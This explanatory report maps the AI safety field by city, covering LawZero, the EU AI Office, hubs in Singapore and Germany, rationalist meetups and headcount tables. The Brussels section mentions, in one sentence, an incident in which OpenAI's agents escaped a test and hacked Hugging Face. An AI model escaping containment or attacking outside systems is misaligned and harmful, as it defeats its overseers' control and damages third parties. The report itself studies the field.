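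LawZero has said that its nonprofit status protects it from market and government pressure. That protection will be weaker if two governments supply most of its budget. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, already praises Scientist AI for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", which is a different aim from making AI safe everywhere.

Many of LawZero's researchers came from Mila, so a Mila student can find a safety job in the building where they trained. However, *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists Montreal among cities with many technical workers and no safety hub. David Krueger's research group is also in Montreal, but a newcomer who doubts Bengio's approach at LawZero has few other local employers.

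### Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, established its AI Office on January 24, 2024, according to the OECD. The office's main job is to apply the AI Act. The act requires companies with the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

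Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had powers that AISI in London lacks. It can demand documents, request access to a model and test it, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe, writes that the office's approach had been very cooperative until then.

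The AI Office has far fewer technical staff than AISI, which has at least 100. The Office employs more than 140 people, but some of its six units do other work, such as promoting the use of AI in health care. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that just over 40 worked in the safety unit. Stan puts the number in that unit at 36.

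Hiring was slow from the start, and the AI Office recruited from the older centers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. The lead scientific adviser post was still empty long after applications closed. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now holds it.

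The two units that do most of the enforcement have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

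More staff would not fix every weakness. The safety unit exists to prevent incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. But it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the law generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) takes this point from a New York Times report.

The AI Office also pays outsiders for technical help, but much of this money goes to organizations outside Brussels. The office offered €9.08 million in six contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR AI of Berkeley leads the group that won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its partners include GovAI in London, SaferAI in Paris and SecureBio in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as SecureBio (2026) announced.

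Brussels has more to offer people who want to work on policy. Talos Network trains Europeans for AI governance jobs, and some of its alumni work at the AI Office. In an appeal for donations, it reported that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 had moved into AI policy and safety roles. Some of them, like some alumni of MATS and GovAI, would probably have found such jobs anyway.

### Singapore and Germany

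Miro Plueckebaum, who also works for GovAI and for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a shared office with a program of events. The hub counted 112 people at its launch party, where members gave short talks about their work at organizations including FAR AI, Apart Research and Truthful AI, all of which started outside Singapore. The office therefore had members who already had jobs when it opened, even though Singapore had few safety employers of its own.

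In July 2026 FAR AI opened its first office outside the United States, in Singapore. *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore* describes the office as a long-term base for Asia. The hub may have helped, since someone from FAR AI was already a member. But Singapore's government also works hard to attract foreign organizations, and its economic development agency published FAR AI's announcement. A state developer is building an AI park, due by 2028, with room for up to 70 companies and 200 homes. The hub is among the organizations interested in it, according to W.Media's *Singapore to build Kampong AI, its first AI park*.

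Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) began as a mostly online network in January 2026. Its founder, the mathematician Jessica Pu Wang, paid for it herself at first. SAIGE received 69 applications for the 22 places in its first mentoring program. It also helped start local groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. SAIGE argues that Germany produces many engineers and scientists who go into ordinary industry because nobody has shown them how to work on AI safety. That is plausible, but 69 applications are weak evidence that many such people exist, particularly as the program was new.

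Its first in-person session, in Berlin, drew 85 people, according to SAIGE's *Talent Needs in AI Safety*. The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that has also given Wang a fellowship, hosted the session. Wang plans a residential program in Berlin, according to the institute's *Jessica Pu Wang*.

Berlin may soon have employers as well. In June 2026 the German government announced a national AI safety institute modeled on Britain's, as DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported. It started work in the city on August 31, according to Fame Systems (2026), but only as a "virtual" team drawn from two existing agencies. People who finish SAIGE's program could apply there or to LawZero's planned office, though neither had many jobs to offer by the autumn.

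### New York, Toronto, Paris, Prague and Beijing

Sam Bowman started the Alignment Research Group at New York University. In 2023, he and his colleagues released a set of difficult science questions for studying how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Specialists got about 65 percent right, while skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even with the internet and half an hour per question. Bowman then moved to Anthropic, a Bay Area company. New York is also home to the United Nations. In 2025, a conference during the week of the General Assembly brought together over 55 experts and 100 guests to discuss how countries could verify AI agreements, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

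Toronto has a shared office, run by Trajectory Labs, and a university with several safety researchers. One of them, David Duvenaud, led a team at Anthropic and then returned. In Prague, Jan Kulveit, formerly of FHI, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University. In 2025 Kulveit, Duvenaud, Krueger and others published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would have less reason to do so if AI filled those roles. Researchers in Prague, Toronto and Montreal wrote the paper together without moving to a hub, though most had already spent time in one.

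Paris has SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. The city also hosted the second conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI in February 2026, according to DFKI's *IASEAI’2026 Conference*.

Concordia AI in Beijing studies AI safety in China and connects Chinese researchers with foreign ones. In July 2025 it helped organize a workshop in Shanghai where British, American and Chinese experts discussed how countries could spot and respond to an AI emergency. A group in Berkeley or London would struggle to do this work, since it depends on the trust of Chinese institutions.

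### The network of government institutes

Government institutes can also share work across borders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. The AI Office represents the EU, and Germany intends its own institute to join, according to LawAI.

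The members compare their testing methods. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method could change the results. A new institute can learn this from the others' experience. Members also fund each other's projects. Canada's institute pledged C$1 million toward AISI's Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

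By 2026 the network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the American institute's new name in 2025, it leaves out "safety". The name describes the joint testing accurately and makes it easier for governments that dislike talk of AI risk to take part. The network has no power to inspect companies or make countries accept its findings. Finland and Norway are leading a proposal, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk's newsletter, the EU supports the proposal and Washington opposes international regulation.

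### The argument over opening more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for shared offices in more cities with many technical workers, such as Seattle, Austin and Denver. Its best argument is that local offices would help people in the middle of their careers. New graduates can easily move to Berkeley, but engineers with a mortgage and children at school often can't, however worried about AI they are. A local office would give them colleagues while they worked remotely or looked for a safety job. It could also help someone start an organization, since founders need people nearby who take their idea seriously and can tell them what is wrong with it.

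The essay also warns that people in a field concentrated in a few places may come to think alike. The worry is reasonable, but new offices would help only if they brought in different people and money. Boston's boot camp uses a London curriculum, and Coefficient Giving has funded groups in Berkeley, London and Boston. If an office opened in Denver with the same courses and donor, people there might mostly repeat what people in Berkeley already think.

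Organizers are probably scarcer than money. Anyone who can run a good office could also run a fellowship or a research group, and in a new center they have little help. Wang, for example, oversaw SAIGE's program and handled its fundraising, outreach and website.

An office can also open too early. Few people will pay for a desk in an empty office, but a safety community may not grow without a place to meet. At LISA's early estimate of $10,000 per person, an office for 20 would cost $200,000 a year. If only eight people came regularly, the cost would be $25,000 per person.

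A new hub could also draw people away from places where they would learn more. This agglomeration argument applies mainly to people who would otherwise have moved. A 23-year-old who stays in Denver because an office opened there, instead of joining a strong team in Berkeley, may lose a lot, while an engineer who was never going to leave Denver loses nothing.

### When a city is ready

Attendance at events is a poor guide to when a city should get a hub, since many people will come to a free talk about AI. A better sign is the number of people in the city who already have a salary or grant for safety work and will commit to using a desk several days a week. Singapore had some of these people when its hub opened. Boston's organizers were right to ask, before signing a lease, who would come.

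The city also needs at least one experienced researcher who will supervise newcomers in person, and an organizer who expects to stay for a couple of years. It helps to ask likely users where they would work if the office didn't open. The case for an office is strong if most would stay in the city and work alone, but a travel grant may do more good if most would move to London or Berkeley.

Organizers could test much of this cheaply by borrowing a room one day a week for three months and counting how many people still come at the end.

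## Rationalist social communities outside Berkeley

Rationalist groups were meeting in several of these cities years before anyone opened a safety office there. In June 2010, a volunteer invited LessWrong readers to meet at the Shakespeare's Head, a pub near Holborn station in London, according to *LessWrong meetup London UK* (2010). DeepMind was new then, and most of London's other safety employers arrived more than a decade later.

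The rationalist community is a social circle that overlaps so heavily with the AI safety profession in Berkeley that people easily confuse the two. Elsewhere, someone at a rationalist meetup may be a teacher or an accountant who enjoys debating statistics, and a safety researcher may never have heard of the meetup.

### What a local group does

Most groups begin with people who read the same websites and want to talk in person. Many newcomers now arrive through Astral Codex Ten (ACX), formerly Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who advertises meetups twice a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed meetups in over 180 cities, mostly in cafés, pubs and parks. The Sydney group usually gets 10 to 30 people, and the Ottawa group expected one or two dozen. An organizer in Baghdad had tried a few times and nobody had come, so he asked readers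 to message him before he made the trip.

Some groups also meet every week or month. London's regular group and Edinburgh's both meet monthly to discuss readings, and Edinburgh's chose three articles about the Pentagon and Anthropic for April 2026. The theme of Copenhagen's spring meetup was existential risk from AI. Neither Edinburgh nor Copenhagen is a center of safety work, so people evidently want to talk about AI even where there are few safety jobs.

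Some members live together in group houses, in Boston as well as Berkeley. Skyler Crossman, who coordinates the ACX meetups worldwide, describes two of the Boston houses in his December 2025 essay *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* He used to sleep at one when he visited, and the other held dinners every Friday. A house like that gives people a place to drop by without planning. Nobody seems to have counted the group houses outside Berkeley.

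The main event of the year is Secular Solstice, a winter evening of songs and speeches. Raymond Arnold, a web developer, held the first one in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment, as Royster reported in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*. The program usually moves from light to darkness and back, as *Secular Solstice Roundup 2025* explains. It begins with human achievements such as science, turns to death and other hard facts, and ends with hope. Boston's 2025 program included poems by Dylan Thomas and Edna St. Vincent Millay and several songs about ships. One speaker told the audience he would slip in something false and asked them to challenge him when they heard it, and several people tried.

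### London, Boston, New York, Berlin and Oxford

London's group was still meeting at the Shakespeare's Head at the end of 2015, when Hazelden (2015) proposed a new name for its gatherings in *Diaspora meetup*. Many readers had moved from LessWrong to other sites, and he wanted to make clear that people didn't have to agree with LessWrong or feel clever enough to attend. The twice-yearly ACX meetup now takes place at Newspeak House in Bethnal Green, where people propose discussions on the day. In 2023 its organizer, Edward Saperia, called it the "largest ACX meetup outside of SF" in *Astral Codex Ten London Meetup*, but he was asking for donations at the time and gave no attendance figure.

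The London meetup is probably large, though. One reader, commenting on a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, called it "very well organised but a bit busy and overwhelming" and proposed a smaller one in South London. Crossman replied that when meetups are within 30 to 60 minutes' travel of each other, he often lists only one, because he prefers one big event to several small ones. Twenty-nine people had registered for the May 2026 meetup seven weeks ahead, according to Newspeak House's *Astral Codex Ten London Meetup*.

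Boston has the best-documented group, partly because Crossman lives there. He moved in November 2019 to be near people he had met at a rationalist gathering in New York. When he tried to schedule a board game night in December 2025, he found a meetup, dinner or party nearly every day of the week. He thinks he could spend any evening there with at least half a dozen people from these circles. Boston's tenth Secular Solstice drew about 45 people that month, according to *Boston Solstice 2025 Retrospective*. The musician who ran it had held earlier ones in his house. He and his family sang most of the songs, and he would have liked more volunteers.

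New York is a meeting place for rationalists from other cities. Its solstice shares a December weekend with the East Coast Rationalist Megameetup, which Crossman also organizes. *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* offered out-of-town visitors sleeping space for three nights, with rationalists expected from across North America. In spring 2026, New York had ACX meetups in a Manhattan park and a Brooklyn apartment. The Manhattan organizer's mailing list is still named after the blog Overcoming Bias.

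Berlin hosts the largest rationalist gathering in Europe, the LessWrong Community Weekend. Volunteers organize the four-day event, which fills a whole hostel. *LessWrong Community Weekend 2026* gave an expected attendance of more than 250. Attendees run over 100 workshops, talks and other activities. The previous year's invitation, *LessWrong Community Weekend 2025*, gave the same attendance figure and called the event the largest rationalist social gathering in the world. Many guests come from other parts of Europe, so attendance doesn't show how many rationalists live in Berlin. The city's own ACX meetup is much smaller. In *ACX Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, its organizer, Milli, expected 25 to 50 people, as in earlier years.

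The spring 2026 list has eleven ACX meetups in the United Kingdom but none in Oxford, despite FHI's long history there. Oxford may still have a group. Crossman prefers one meetup per area, which could explain the gap, since Reading is on the list and is only about half an hour away by train. Oxford did have an ACX meetup in October 2021, when its organizer called himself a bottleneck and invited someone more diligent to join or replace him. Oxford's rationalists may also have less need for a separate group because the city has so many effective altruists.

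| Event | People | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bay Area solstice, December 2025 | Nearly 500 | News report |
| Boston solstice, December 2025 | About 45 | Organizer's count |
| Berlin weekend, 2026 | More than 250 | Invitation |
| Berlin ACX meetup, May 2026 | 25 to 50 | Organizer's forecast |
| London ACX meetup, May 2026 | 29 | Registrations seven weeks ahead |

Only the Boston figure comes from a count by someone who was there. The Bay Area solstice was about eleven times the size of Boston's, but it drew travelers from as far away as Paris and Berlin.

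Surveys provide little information about rationalist communities in individual cities. In *2022 Survey Results*, 51.1 percent of the LessWrong users who gave a country lived in the United States, 10.8 percent in the United Kingdom and 5.9 percent in Germany. Only about 186 people answered, so the German share is 11 people, and country figures can't separate Boston from Berkeley. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* collected new data, partly to help meetup organizers, but no results seem to have been published. Surveys of effective altruists do record cities, and at least one had slightly more respondents from London than from the Bay Area. But many effective altruists aren't rationalists, so this is weak evidence about rationalist meetups.

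### Whether safety jobs change the local group

A professional hub could bring a rationalist group new members, because people who move to a city for work usually want friends there. It could also weaken the group by drawing its most active members into work events, or it could make hardly any difference.

The evidence mostly suggests that new members come through Alexander's blog. Crossman (2024) welcomed people who had just joined the mailing list at Boston's spring 2024 meetup in *Post-ACX Everywhere Welcome!*. In *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective*, Alexander reported on an earlier round of meetups, 40 of which had usable data. The number of new people who signed up averaged 77 percent of the group's previous regular attendance, with an average of 170 percent where Alexander came in person and 58 percent elsewhere. He found the overall figure implausibly large and didn't know how many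 of these people would come back. The cities he visited may also have had more readers to begin with. Still, a popular blogger can clearly draw many people to a meetup in a city with no AI safety employers.

London's meetup was already big enough for Saperia to boast about in 2023, before most of the city's current AI safety jobs existed. Some of the people who have since come to work at AISI or Anthropic have probably gone to Newspeak House, but no London organizer seems to have said how many, or whether they stayed involved.

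Boston is a slightly better test of whether student safety clubs bring people into the local rationalist group. The clubs there have grown a lot since 2022, and if they were bringing people in, attendance at the 2025 solstice celebration should have risen. It was similar to past years, but the celebration was held on December 27, when most students are away, so the test isn't a fair one.

The best description of work crowding out social life comes from a Berkeley resident, who replied to Crossman's essay that the city is "uniquely weird because of how professionalized it is" and that having so many competing events can make it harder to find a community. London may have a mild version of this. The undated invitation *Paperclip Club AI Safety Meetup* offered technical alignment researchers from different labs their own evening to make friends, also at Newspeak House. A researcher with one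 free evening might choose it over the general meetup. But according to the invitation, most London researchers had hardly had a chance to meet each other, so the club may have attracted people who weren't going to rationalist events anyway.

Washington has many AI policy jobs but, by one account, little rationalist social life. An organizer who lives just outside the city, in Virginia, commented on the same essay that he had tried to get enough people for regular casual events in Washington, but more often ends up driving to Maryland, where there are groups in Rockville and Baltimore. This could be because work takes up people's evenings in Washington, or equally because rationalists live where rents are lower.

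New York and Berlin are the strongest evidence that a rationalist community can do well without a professional hub. Both cities have few AI safety employers, yet New York rationalists started the solstice celebration, and Berlin's community weekend reached its thirteenth year. London has far more safety jobs than either city. Its ACX meetup may well be larger than Berlin's, but there is no reliable attendance figure for London, which also has more than twice Berlin's population.

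The number of cities in Astral Codex Ten's worldwide meetup rounds has barely changed since 2021. *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) announced meetups in 170 cities, and the two rounds of 2025 and the spring round of 2026 each had just over 180. AI safety employment grew several-fold over the same period. Most of these cities have no safety jobs, so the count can't show what happened inside London or Boston, but it suggests that the social community isn't growing along with the profession.

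Safety jobs probably have little effect on whether a city has a rationalist group, and their effect on who attends is unknown. The evidence is all anecdotal except for a few attendance figures. Organizers could learn a lot by adding a question about work to the feedback survey they already send after ACX meetups.

### Having one without the other

In Berkeley, AI safety work and rationalist social life often share the same people and buildings. Arnold now helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue. The guest list for his December 2025 solstice included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, and visitors could stay at Lighthaven. The Berkeley ACX meetup, which Astral Codex Ten's *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday* calls "usually our biggest", took place there in June 2026. nomagicpill's *LessOnline 2026* describes frontier lab employees having dinner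 with hedge fund founders and cinematographers at another Berkeley gathering that year.

AI also shapes the solstice celebrations. Arnold told the Bay Area audience that he didn't think humanity was going to make it. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, he wrote that he expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism, and that such an evening should not happen every year. Three weeks later, no song or speech on Boston's program had AI in its title.

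People can live in Berkeley and enjoy rationalist events without working in AI safety, but a job in the field seems to help them settle in. One person who moved there from New York called the move "an incredibly good decision" socially and said she was thriving in a way she hadn't in any other city. She also thought she had been lucky, since she had heard of people who came without a professional connection and took years to find a good circle of friends.

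Outside Berkeley, AI safety work and rationalist social life are easier to separate. A researcher in London can work at AISI or from a desk at LISA, meet colleagues from other labs, and never go to a rationalist meetup. There is no sign that employers there would mind. Someone in Boston, New York or Berlin can have a busy rationalist social life while working as a programmer or a nurse. London offers both, though it has fewer rationalist events than Berkeley.

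Crossman acknowledges that Berkeley still has more rationalists than any other city, but he thinks the gap is smaller than people expect. He organizes events in Boston and New York, so he has a reason to want this to be true. But he has seen some people move to Berkeley after a wonderful weekend at Lighthaven and then find that about half of the friends they made there live in Austin, Seattle or New York. He advises asking people where they live before moving to be near them.

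## Has the concentration in Berkeley been reversed? The numbers

A city can have a busy rationalist community and hardly any safety jobs, so meetups can't show where people work on AI safety professionally. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 people, 300 in technical research and 100 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* raised the estimate to 1,100, with about 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

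McAleese listed the organizations and their sizes but didn't sort the jobs by city. Nearly all of the organizations can still be placed on a map.

### How good the counts are

McAleese found organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool. He then guessed how many people at each one worked on safety by looking at its website, its publications and its staff on LinkedIn.

The two counts exaggerate the field's growth. Going from 100 non-technical workers to 500 in three years would take about 71 percent growth a year, but the trend McAleese fitted to his newer data rises by only about 30 percent. At that rate, there would have been about 230 non-technical workers in 2022. His technical trend of 21 percent a year gives about 340 technical workers, for a total of 570 instead of 400. That total is probably too high, because the newer data assign each organization its 2025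 size from the day it opened. The field therefore seems to have grown to between two and nearly three times its 2022 size, and part of the apparent growth came from McAleese finding groups he had missed.

He has certainly missed others. A researcher at Stuart Russell's center in Berkeley pointed out that the analysis counts only people at organizations that call themselves safety organizations, so it leaves out academics who work on safety under another name, and many Chinese groups. McAleese had already suspected that he was undercounting universities. In a 2024 comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he wrote that safety work in academia had probably grown faster than the new EA organizations. Readers on LessWrong thought his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too small. One noticed that his estimates for past years keep going up, and suggested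 that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than his latest count.

A looser definition makes the field much larger. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, found about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022. Forty percent had American authors, 19 percent European and 12 percent Chinese, and the most productive institutions included Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. But ETO included subjects such as gender bias and algorithmic fairness, and most of the authors probably wouldn't consider themselves part of a field centered in Berkeley.

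Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. If his trends continued, the total reached about 1,400 by September.

### Technical work, city by city

McAleese's technical list has 604 FTEs at groups that were still active in 2025. Putting each group in the city of its main office gives this map:

| Place | Groups and their FTEs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bay Area | Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29, MATS 20, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Constellation 18, FAR AI 15, OpenAI 15, Transluce 15, Center for Human-Compatible AI 10, Redwood Research 10, Jacob Steinhardt's group 9, Palisade Research 6, Realm Labs 6, Center for AI Safety 5, Dawn Song's group 5, Meta 5, Tilde 5, Alignment Research Center 4, Guide Labs 4, Softmax 3, Truthful AI 3, Virtue AI 3, Simplex 2 | 283 (47%) |
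| London | AISI 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19, Conjecture 10, LISA and related programs 10, Formation Research 2, ARIA 1 | 122 (20%) |
| Oxford and Cambridge, England | Geodesic 4, Aligned AI 2 | 6 (1%) |
| Greater Boston | David Bau's group 12, Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group 10, Harvard's student team 5, Max Tegmark's group 5, Steven Byrnes 1 | 33 (5%) |
| Other cities | Montreal: David Krueger's group 15, LawZero 10. Pittsburgh: Vincent Conitzer's group 8, Gray Swan AI 3. Prague: ACS 5, GoodAI 5. Madison: Sharon Li's group 10. Beijing: Yaodong Yang's group 10. New York: He He's group 4. Amherst: Scott Niekum's group 4. Zurich: Lakera 3. Washington: Shi Feng's group 3. Louisville: Roman Yampolskiy 1 | 81 (13%) |
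| Remote or unclear | Apart Research 30, Timaeus 8, Dovetail 5, EleutherAI 5, Epoch AI 5, PIBBSS 5, Aether 3, Cadenza Labs 3, CaML 3, Contramont 3, Meaning Alignment Institute 3, CORAL 2, Decode Research 2, Luthien 1, Orthogonal 1 | 79 (13%) |

Several of these assignments are doubtful. DeepMind's safety team has people in California as well as London, and MATS has staff in London as well as Berkeley. McAleese lists Krueger's group under Cambridge, but it is now in Montreal. The 80,000 Hours job board lists METR, FAR AI and Palisade as open to remote staff, so some of their 52 people probably live outside the Bay Area. Small startups such as Realm Labs could be in the wrong row, but they are too small to change the totals much. MATS, Constellation and LISA mostly run programs and offices for researchers. Leaving them out lowers the Bay Area's share to 44 percent and doesn't change Britain's.

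The larger uncertainty is the size of the company teams. McAleese's figure for Anthropic is 40 people worldwide, but according to one report, the company had about 60 safety researchers in London alone in April 2026. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Bay Area | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As assigned above | 47% | 21% |
| A third of DeepMind's team is in California | 49% | 20% |
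| Krueger's group is still in Cambridge | 47% | 24% |
| A quarter of MATS's staff is in London | 46% | 22% |
| A quarter of METR, FAR AI and Palisade staff live elsewhere | 45% | 21% |
| All 79 people in the last row live in Britain | 47% | 34% |
| All 79 live in the Bay Area | 60% | 21% |
| Company teams are three times as large as listed | 51% | 24% |
| Company teams are five times as large as listed | 54% | 26% |
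| Five times as large, with 60 of Anthropic's people in London | 48% | 32% |
| The list misses another 302 people, none in the Bay Area or Britain | 31% | 14% |

The Bay Area is well ahead of Britain in every row. Larger company teams raise the Bay Area's share because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are headquartered there, but they also raise Britain's because of DeepMind. Once the company teams are large, their location matters nearly as much as their size. Moving 60 of Anthropic's researchers to London lowers the Bay Area's share by six points, and making every team five times larger raises it by only slightly more.

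The Bay Area's share falls far below half only in the last row, which assumes that McAleese missed a third of all technical safety workers and that they all work outside the Bay Area, in places like Pittsburgh or Shanghai. That is extreme, but the objection about academics also implies a lower share, because universities are much more spread out than safety nonprofits. So the Bay Area probably has between a third and a half of the world's technical safety workers, and closer to half if only people at dedicated organizations count.

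### Governance work, city by city

The non-technical list has 489 FTEs and looks very different.

| Place | Groups and their FTEs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | GovAI 40, AISI 25, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, Ada Lovelace Institute 15, ControlAI 10, Google DeepMind 10, Forethought 8, Center on Long-Term Risk 5, Centre for Long-Term Resilience 5, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk 3 | 146 (30%) |
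| Continental Europe | European AI Office 50, SaferAI 14, Simon Institute 10, CeSIA 5 | 79 (16%) |
| Bay Area | AI Objectives Institute 16, Open Philanthropy 15, OpenAI 10, AI Futures Project 5, Center for AI Safety 5, MIRI 5, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI 5, AI Impacts 3, AI Lab Watch 1 | 65 (13%) |
| China | Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence 12, China AI Safety and Development Association 10, Concordia AI 8, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance 5 | 35 (7%) |
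| Washington | CSET 20, CAISI 10 | 30 (6%) |
| New York | AI Now Institute 15 | 15 (3%) |
| Remote, spread out or unclear | Epoch AI 20, PauseAI 20, The Future Society 18, CARMA 10, Future of Life Institute 10, Safe AI Forum 8, Encode 7, AI Whistleblower Initiative 5, Cosmos Institute 5, Rethink Priorities 5, Transformative Futures Institute 4, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI 3, AI Standards Lab 2, AI Policy Institute 1, International AI Governance Alliance 1 | 119 (24%) |

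The most doubtful Bay Area classifications are those of the AI Objectives Institute, which may have much of its staff elsewhere, and CARMA, which may belong in Berkeley. Adding CARMA would bring the Bay Area's share to 15 percent. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge thought that only about a quarter of its 25 people worked on the risks of very advanced AI. Counting only those people would lower Britain's share to 27 percent. He also couldn't see why the list included DeepMind's governance team but not Anthropic's. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had 30 governance staff, the Bay Area's share would rise to 21 percent and Britain's would stay at 30 percent.

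Washington's 6 percent seems too low. The list omits RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Horizon Institute. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff in 2021, but McAleese listed 20 because he counted only the part he thought concerned safety. Washington would need another 116 people to equal Britain. RAND's two AI security teams have more than 15 people, and Horizon had placed over 80 fellows by early 2026, though some work on biotechnology and others have finished their fellowships. Washington is therefore probably ahead of the Bay Area in governance, and it could be close to Britain.

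Adding the two lists together, the Bay Area has 32 percent of the field and Britain 25 percent.

### What changed after 2022

The lists give founding and closing dates, so they also show which organizations existed in 2022. McAleese's newer method uses each organization's 2025 size for every year, which overstates the 2022 total but keeps the arithmetic simple. For technical work, the 2022 count adds back three groups that closed in 2024: MIRI's research team, the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's group in New York. It also puts Krueger's group back in Cambridge.

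| | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical, Bay Area | 184 (48%) | 283 (47%) |
| Technical, London | 40 (10%) | 122 (20%) |
| Technical, Oxford and Cambridge | 27 (7%) | 6 (1%) |
| Technical, greater Boston | 33 (9%) | 33 (5%) |
| Technical, all other places and remote | 102 (26%) | 160 (26%) |
| Governance, United Kingdom | 111 (38%) | 146 (30%) |
| Governance, Bay Area | 54 (18%) | 65 (13%) |
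| Governance, Washington | 20 (7%) | 30 (6%) |
| Governance, continental Europe | 10 (3%) | 79 (16%) |
| Governance, all other places and remote | 99 (34%) | 169 (35%) |

Because the table holds each organization's size constant, it leaves out Anthropic's growth, and all the growth it shows comes from new organizations. Boston shows no growth after 2022 only because McAleese lists no new group there.

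McAleese's older method has the opposite fault. It assumes that each organization began with one person in its founding year and grew steadily to its present size. Applied to the technical list, it gives about 160 people in 2022, far fewer than the 300 he counted at the time. By this estimate, half were in the Bay Area and 16 percent in London. Britain as a whole had 29 percent, because the Future of Humanity Institute and Krueger's group make up a larger share when the other organizations are small.

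Britain's share of technical work rose under one method and fell under the other. London's share rose and the Bay Area's hardly changed under both.

The Bay Area's share of the whole field seems to have fallen. It was 35 percent in 2022, according to the table, and 32 percent in 2025. The 2022 share would be about 40 percent if technical work made up three-quarters of the field, as McAleese thought at the time. The share fell mainly because governance work, which mostly takes place elsewhere, grew faster than technical work.

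### Job listings, fellowships and surveys

Job advertisements offer a partial check, as they usually give a location. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a LessWrong discussion from March 2023, reported that of the 112 AI safety and policy roles on 80,000 Hours' board, 61 (54 percent) were in San Francisco and 16 (14 percent) were in London. These shares are not far from the calculated technical shares for 2022. The discussion took place a month before the British government announced the taskforce that became AISI.

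In November 2026, the board's page of recommended employers showed 94 open roles at organizations tagged only with the American West Coast and 49 at those tagged only with Britain. The ratio had fallen from nearly four to one to about two to one. This is weak evidence because the tags describe employers, not individual jobs. All 28 of Google DeepMind's roles count as British, for example, but its safety team also recruits in San Francisco. The page also had no figure for AISI.

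*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of listings from the same board, up to March 2026. AISI, a single government institute in London, placed 215 of them, almost as many as the 253 from Anthropic, the largest safety employer in San Francisco. But one advertisement can fill several posts, and AISI's number probably overstates its growth because its short contracts force it to replace people more often.

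According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), listings on the board rose throughout 2023, leveled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. When 80,000 Hours advertised for its own headhunting team in 2026, it preferred people in London, the Bay Area or, for some roles, Washington. It matches candidates with safety employers, so it has good reason to be near both London and the Bay Area.

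Fellowship places show the same split between technical and governance work. MATS planned to put most of its 120 summer places in Berkeley, and GovAI planned to put its roughly 100 places for the year in London and Washington. But these figures only cover where people train, and many fellows leave afterward.

Grant totals are a poor guide to where people work, because a few huge awards dominate them. By that measure, the money Canada and Germany have promised LawZero would by itself make Montreal one of the world's largest safety centers.

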